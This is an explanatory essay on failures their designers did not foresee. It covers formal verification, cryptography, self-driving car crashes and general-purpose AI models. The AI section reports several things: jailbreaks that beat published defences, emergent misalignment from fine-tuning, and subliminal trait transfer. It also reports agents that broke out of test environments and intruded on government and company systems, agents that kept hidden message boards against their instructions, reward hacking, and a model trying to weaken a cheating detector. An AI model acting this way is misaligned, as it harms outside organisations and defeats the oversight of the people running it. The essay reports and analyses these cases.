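In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which spread work or data across several computers. They found 16. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, very large messages could crash a server. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Three research systems are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if proofs prevent bugs in the parts they cover but not in the code, specifications and tools they depend on.

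The best-known verified program is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system. The original proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of program, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). When the developers published the result in 2009, they stated that it assumed the correctness of the compiler that translates the program for the processor, about 600 lines of hand-written machine-level code, the start-up code, and the hardware, including the handling of its caches. A later proof removed the compiler from this list by covering the translated code. Another showed that the kernel could keep one program's data from reaching another, but explicitly left out timing. The developers later had to add a defence against Meltdown to the version for Intel processors. The proofs had not made this defence unnecessary because they relied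 on the stated assumptions about the hardware and did not cover timing.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, describes a newer case. Kirancodes ran many unusual inputs through a data-compression program verified in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which the program ran. The theorem about the program could still be sound, because it did not cover the runtime.

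Specifications can be wrong even for short exercises. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the specifications arguably erroneous, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. Specifications for important software probably receive more scrutiny, but they are also longer. For some systems, nobody knows how to write a specification. An image classifier, for example, would need a formal definition of a picture of a stop sign. This difficulty is one reason it is hard to prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

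### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Proofs now take far less work to produce with AI. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs are necessary because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software.

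The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test program passes an input to part of a library and checks for a crash. Claude turned the tests into theorems stating that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 test programs, about two per library, each running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

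A 64-megabyte file contains about 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, and no amount of testing could try them all. An attacker may construct malicious files with a trick no security researcher has seen, but within the model those files cannot crash these programs. In this sense a proof does rule out attacks nobody has listed, though the people who write it must still list the harms and describe the machine.

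The people writing a proof still have to think of the harms. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing satisfies the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The theorems also do not cover side channels or functions that the test programs never call. Most computers and phones have Intel-type or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The figure of 123 counts only successes, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove safe.

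Other recent projects have extended some of these limits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard, which is a stronger result than showing that it does not crash. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a proof covering a complete program on the processor family most PCs use. Like Claude's proof, it applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

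### The case for proof

A proof eliminates a whole class of failure within its model. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor.

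Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it hardly matters if an AI writes nonsense, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof. People can concentrate on the other 26,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the total. Omissions are still hard to notice in a text that long, and the checker can't detect them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Their company sells verification and so benefits from this argument, but the errors in the Lean benchmark support it.

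Attempting a proof can be useful even when the proof remains unfinished, because it forces people to state what should happen in odd cases. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about them. The work had produced 418 bug reports by the time 16 per cent of the code was done. About 55 concerned faults that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Python has no precise written definition, so nobody had had to decide what should happen if, for example, an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. In seL4, testing had found 16 defects before the proof exposed another 144.

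These benefits depend on people reading the theorem as well as the claim that a system is verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Proofs about cryptographic protocols usually depend on a further assumption, that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. In simplified form, they show that for a given amount of computing

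Pr(attacker breaks the protocol) ≤ Pr(attacker solves the problem) + δ

where δ is tiny. If somebody finds a fast way to solve the problem, the inequality remains true, but the right-hand side is close to one and the protocol has no guarantee left.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so replacing faulty software or shielding a device would not remove them.

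The companies had told the US government first, and they see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say in the announcement whether both found the same weakness or how much computing an attack would need. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

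The weaknesses are probably in public-key algorithms, the kind that lets strangers agree on a secret key or check a signature, because the companies recommend a faster move to standards that replace those algorithms. These are the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published three days earlier, they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the government's call for a faster move.

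Cryptographers knew of the general danger. Their hardness assumptions are unproved, and they test them by trying to break them. The particular weaknesses were unknown, at least in public. The replacement was ready because governments and companies had prepared for a different threat, a future quantum computer that could break the older algorithms.

Outsiders cannot judge how severe the weaknesses are while the methods remain secret. They could more easily judge an attack that Anthropic's researchers published in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model helped them weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the attack by running the code for a few hours against a reduced version of the scheme.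 The attack affected no production system, but the new post-quantum standards, like HAWK, depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

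## Which situations did the designers of self-driving cars not foresee?

The makers of self-driving cars cannot list every situation their vehicles will meet. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the road an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. One of their examples is an automatic emergency brake. If S is the set of states that engineers know to be safe, they want to prove that

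EB(S) ⊆ S

If the brake (EB) acts while the car is in one of the states in the set S, the car stays within S. But somebody has to define S first, and the car's sensors have to detect which state the car is in.

Self-driving cars recognise objects by machine learning. Engineers show the software many labelled examples, and it extracts statistical patterns from them instead of following a written description of, say, a pedestrian. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, notes that such software has "no requirements" in the usual sense (Koopman, 2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*), so testers have no document to check it against. His team found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training examples included no rain or construction zones.

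Familiar objects can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A system could be trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning the difference.

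Traditional safety standards mainly cover parts that stop meeting their specification. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a self-driving car, so the car can be dangerous even when every part works. A newer standard, ISO 21448, deals with this problem.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

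The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the neighbouring lane and nowhere by turns |
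| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her previous positions. It then treated her as a new object and predicted her path from the typical behaviour of that kind of object. For vehicles and bicycles, this usually meant following their lane. The software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, though it could do so if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian for long enough.

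The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared false alarms, and they expected the human operator to take over. They had also limited automatic braking to less than the car was capable of. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

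The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one the previous autumn, partly to run more cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's own might interfere with each other.

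Uber knew that people crossed in the middle of the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to watch for them. But the software's assumptions about where pedestrians go did not include mid-road crossings. This is closer to the neglect of fire in the war plans than to an unknown effect. The problem with the discarded tracking record may have been unforeseen, since the NTSB does not report that anyone had considered what would happen to an object the software kept reclassifying.

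Uber later changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, left Volvo's system switched on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes work for this accident, but the engineers already knew what the software had to detect. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

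### The car that moved off again

By 2023 the company Cruise was running cars in San Francisco with nobody inside. On the evening of 2 October, one of these cars and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction had stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

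In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the timing from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. Even after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it sped up slightly instead.

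A safety feature caused the dragging. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car was designed either to stay still or to pull over out of traffic, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software mistook this collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. The car's body had partly hidden the woman from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped only because her body was making a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

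Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to learn when the same thing might happen again. It then recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still in this case.

Some of Cruise's staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident, and used terms such as "insane hypothetical". Probably nobody had listed the exact sequence of two vehicles and a thrown pedestrian. But a person trapped under a car after a collision is a much less unusual scenario, and Cruise's own technical investigators conceded that an alert human driver would have stopped to find out what happened. Cruise had listed collisions and planned a response to them, but the plan relied on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit. As with the moon at Thule, whether the failure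 counts as unlisted depends on how broadly one describes it.

The car's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them. He suspects the designers wanted cars to move out of the way quickly because the public had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking the streets.

### Too many questions at once

Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis in the same city had the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

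Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During a large power cut one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

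A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait half an hour. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests are nearly independent, so usually only a few cars need help at the same time. The power cut removed that independence, much as the cable fire at Browns Ferry disabled safety systems that were supposed to fail separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that cars could lose contact with the people who help them.

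Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, remote workers may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It is now giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised to improve its emergency plans. The change should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, and with it the risk of congestion. But the cars will also cross some junctions without the confirmation Waymo used to want, which increases the risk of a wrong decision.

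A dark traffic light was a listed hazard, and the cars mostly handled it. But Waymo had not planned for thousands of dark lights on the same afternoon, although power cuts and earthquakes are familiar in San Francisco. The service as a whole lacked the capacity to handle them, and testing a single car at a dark junction would not have revealed this.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Each company fixed the fault that had embarrassed it, but Koopman argues that a manufacturer could keep doing this for a very long time and still have a dangerous car. In his 2018 talk, he imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and a manufacturer that tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it sees.

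The result depends on how many different surprises there are. Suppose there are N kinds, each occurring r times per mile. The chance that a given kind does not appear in m miles of testing is about e^(−rm), so the rate of surprises left after all the repairs is

N × r × e^(−rm)

In Koopman's first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of driving, the manufacturer sees each kind about ten times and fixes it, after which the car meets a surprise about once in 22 billion miles. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, the manufacturer sees and fixes about a thousand surprises, nearly all different. These are only 1 per cent of the kinds, so the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

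Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many different very rare events that together they make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if the road is like this, simply driving the car and fixing each failure may never make it safe enough. Test tracks and simulations do not solve the problem by themselves because, according to Koopman, they test only what somebody has thought of.

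The two cases are illustrations, and nobody has measured N for real roads. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. His calculation also assumes that each repair removes exactly one kind of surprise, but some remove several. By keeping an object's past positions, Uber's software could better predict the path of anything it had trouble classifying, including things no engineer had imagined. Other repairs don't fully remove even one kind. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

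Koopman now defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, and argues that every mistake a car makes without an equipment fault is an edge case. This definition makes the argument harder to test. It counts the woman in Tempe as an edge case, although people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. The Tempe case is better evidence of poor preparation for a common event than of a heavy tail. The San Francisco dragging supports Koopman's argument more strongly because it required an unusual sequence of events.

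In his view, the industry has already conceded that it cannot train cars for every situation, because it employs remote workers to help with the rest. Remote help works only if the car requests it when needed and the worker understands the scene, has the time and the controls to act, and makes few mistakes. Cruise's car moved before anyone could send it guidance, while Waymo's cars requested help but received responses too late.

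### Average safety and rare failures

A self-driving car can have failures its designers did not foresee and still be no more dangerous than a human driver. In December 2025 Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety", but gave no crash rates with the claim.

Even 100 million miles of driving is too little to estimate a death rate reliably. American traffic kills about one person per 80 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two deaths over that distance. Any comparison also depends on which human drivers, roads and crashes it includes. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to judging self-driving cars by average risk alone, partly because a like-for-like human baseline is hard to find and partly because total risk can fall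 while some of it shifts to other people. If a new car halved passenger deaths but killed more pedestrians, it could improve the average and still be unacceptable.

A self-driving car can have a low average crash rate and still fail in many situations its designers did not foresee. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has one. The robotaxi's rate is 75 per cent lower, even if all its crashes happen in situations its designers never considered. It may avoid common accidents because it does not drink, tire or look at a phone, but still handle a rare situation worse than most people would.

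Cruise's managers had to weigh these two kinds of evidence the day after the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until engineers had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars running because of their overall record. But that record contained almost no information about what the cars would do with a person underneath them. Every driverless car in the fleet also had the same collision software, so they could all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers do not automatically share each other's mistakes. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide on 26 October, two days after California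 suspended its permit.

Crash rates also leave out harm that does not involve a crash. A robotaxi that waits at a dark junction for half an hour does not add to the injury figures, even if it blocks an ambulance.

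## Which failures of general-purpose AI models surprised their developers?

The makers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation it will meet, even though its only task is driving. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed task, so the situations it will meet are even harder to list. Developers train it on vast amounts of text, adjust its behaviour with further training, and then find out from tests and users what it does. Some of the failures they found this way surprised nearly everyone in the field, while others matched warnings that researchers had published years earlier.

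### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported a strange weakness in image-recognition software. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, is about programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The researchers took a photograph x that a network F labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and had a computer search for the smallest change r that gave

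F(x + r) = the wrong label

Almost invisible changes to pictures of a school bus, a dog and several other things caused an image-recognition network to classify all of the pictures as ostriches. Many of the altered pictures also caused errors in networks trained on different photographs.

Ordinary testing had missed this because engineers measured accuracy on new photographs of the same kind as the training ones. Adding random noise would probably not have exposed it either. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained why in 2014, using a simplified classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of n values by at most ε. By raising the values with positive weights and lowering the rest, the attacker changes the total by

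ε × n × m

where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are of similar size, they typically change the total by only about ε × √n × m. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change has almost 400 times the effect of the random one. In the best-known example, a change of about one step on a 256-step brightness scale turned a panda into a "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

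Computer security specialists had more reason to expect trouble. They had studied ways to get past spam filters since about 2004, and a team led by Battista Biggio published its own attacks on classifiers in 2013. As with the moon at Thule, people near the field already knew some of this, but they did not know how small a change could fool a classifier.

### Defences against the wrong changes

Researchers who wanted to build defences needed a threat model, and most chose small pixel changes. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) gives the usual condition. A network F is ε-locally robust at a picture x if

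F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the distance between two pictures, which researchers measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The condition is precise enough to prove and makes defences easy to compare. But an attacker can also rotate a picture or put a sticker on a real stop sign, which changes many pixels a lot without confusing a person.

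Robustness guarantees did not always carry over even from one measure of distance to another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) examined networks trained for provable robustness under the ℓ∞ distance. Under the ℓ2 distance, the proofs could not rule out an error rate above 99 per cent. Attacks failed on many of the pictures, so the networks may have been much more robust than anyone could prove.

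Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, invented four new kinds of attack, including artificial fog and snow, and found that existing defences provided little protection. However, *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that training against a richer kind of attack also made networks more robust to others. Several more methods helped against the attacks in a 2023 revision of Kang's benchmark, which included eighteen new ones. But an "unforeseen" attack in a benchmark is one that the network was not trained on. The benchmark's designers had foreseen it, just as the psychologists who pruned the car diagram knew which branches were missing.

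With language models, attackers mostly write text instead of altering pixels. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers tried to block. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the twelve.

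Anthropic did better with separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. In tests it described in early 2025, outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Somebody found one during a week-long public trial that February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a later failure that involved no attack. The classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. No amount of testing the classifiers themselves could have revealed this.

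### Insecure code and hostility to humans

Researchers call a model *misaligned* when its behaviour diverges from what its developers intended. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had accidentally produced broad misalignment while studying whether models can describe their own habits. One of their models had learned to write insecure code.

Betley's team *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned. Some called for enslaving humans, and some praised Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no such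 answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is a better guide to how often the behaviour appears. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 50 per cent of the time.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments that narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it mattered.

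The team had unusually direct evidence that specialists did not expect this. Before publishing, they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The team announced this only informally, so it is unclear what share of the field would have agreed. The unprompted hostility was new, but specialists could have expected the weaker safeguards, because in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data were harmless.

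Other groups soon repeated the result. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models, the smallest with half a billion weights, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports. That month an OpenAI team found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the model give misaligned answers. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment.

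*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. This fits Qi's results. It less easily explains why similar code did no comparable damage in the educational control, unless the weakening also depends on the apparent intention behind the code. The OpenAI account explains the control more simply, because a teacher who supplies a flawed program is not a dubious character. Nobody could have predicted the 20 per cent figure from either account. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes the broader complaint that researchers can provoke misaligned behaviour but cannot fully explain it or confidently prevent it.

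### A preference hidden in numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. After fine-tuning, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent.

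The same thing happened when the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the students still gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of the questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for the untouched model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's training moves its weights a small distance ε in direction d. For any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about εJd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate those outputs, its weights move by a multiple of JᵀJd. The part of this movement along d is proportional to

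d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

If a student model has the same starting weights as its teacher, it can be shown mathematically that imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's other traits, or at worst leaves it where it was. The argument fails if the starting weights differ. Consistent with this, traits generally did not pass between unrelated models in the experiments.

The theorem covers a single small step and does not predict how large the effect will be. Still, it needs no new mathematics, so somebody could have derived it years earlier. There was also an experimental hint in 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a student network to imitate a teacher that recognised handwritten digits, leaving out every example of the digit 3. After one simple adjustment, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. But this student learned from the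 teacher's detailed probabilities, which carry far more information than a list of numbers, so the owl result did not obviously follow.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 with Gemma, an open model from Google, and traced it mostly to a few points in the data where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different numbers. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The title may overstate the finding. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but Cloud's clearest results came from that service. Cloud's team also saw a version of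 the effect in a small digit-recognising network without LoRA.

The finding matters because developers often screen text from other models for harmful content before training on it. This screening works only if a harmful trait is visible in the text. If LoRA is the main cause, developers can avoid much of the danger by training all the weights instead, but they had no reason to consider the choice before 2025.

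### Agents that left their tests

An AI *agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency. The agent lacked the usual safeguards in OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information or patient records.

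Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

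OpenAI disclosed other cases of misbehaving agents in 2026. In a case the company called "unprecedented", an agent under test reached the open internet and hacked a prominent startup, according to Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. Scientific American describes agents that used one of OpenAI's internal software systems as a message board for weeks, sharing passwords and dividing up work. After the company rebuilt the system and deleted the board, the agents set up another by a different method. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* adds that agents left messages for one another on ten more outside websites, against their instructions.

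Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American that people were grouping such incidents with those in which OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Checking the network connection would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but an agent that looks for a way out will also try openings that the checkers missed.

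Although this behaviour was called "unprecedented", researchers had argued since at least 2008 that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist obstacles. OpenAI had also seen a small example itself. Its safety documentation for the model o1, published in September 2024, described a security exercise in which the target failed to start, and the model exploited an error in the surrounding test system to get the answer. OpenAI noted at the time that this resembled the behaviour theorists had warned about. Unlike the recording from Yucca, the documentation was public, and other laboratories could read it.

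Developers seem to have been unprepared for failures in such ordinary circumstances. An agent with no hostile goal broke into a government website while trying to answer a question about health spending, because the data was locked. The cooperation between agents that lasted for weeks is more likely to have been a real surprise. Tests that examine one run at a time, like tests of one robotaxi at a dark junction, would have been poorly suited to finding it.

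### Failures that researchers had predicted

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes it with examples such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its cameras. Later that year, OpenAI published a case in which software playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of racing.

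Language models have since done what the paper described. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes more than 100 solutions to test tasks that METR judged to be cheating, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The problem also occurs in everyday use. In August 2026 an AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), pointed out that its published guidance had warned of such shortcuts.

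Predicting reward hacking in writing did not prevent it, because developers still have to find each loophole in each task. Its side effects were harder to foresee. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model which had learned to cheat on real training tasks became misaligned in other ways. In about 12 per cent of trials, it tried to weaken a program for detecting such cheating. This was the insecure-code effect again, but it arose from ordinary training rather than from a deliberately bad set of examples. The remedy also resembled Betley's educational control. When the researchers stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

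### What the safety frameworks list

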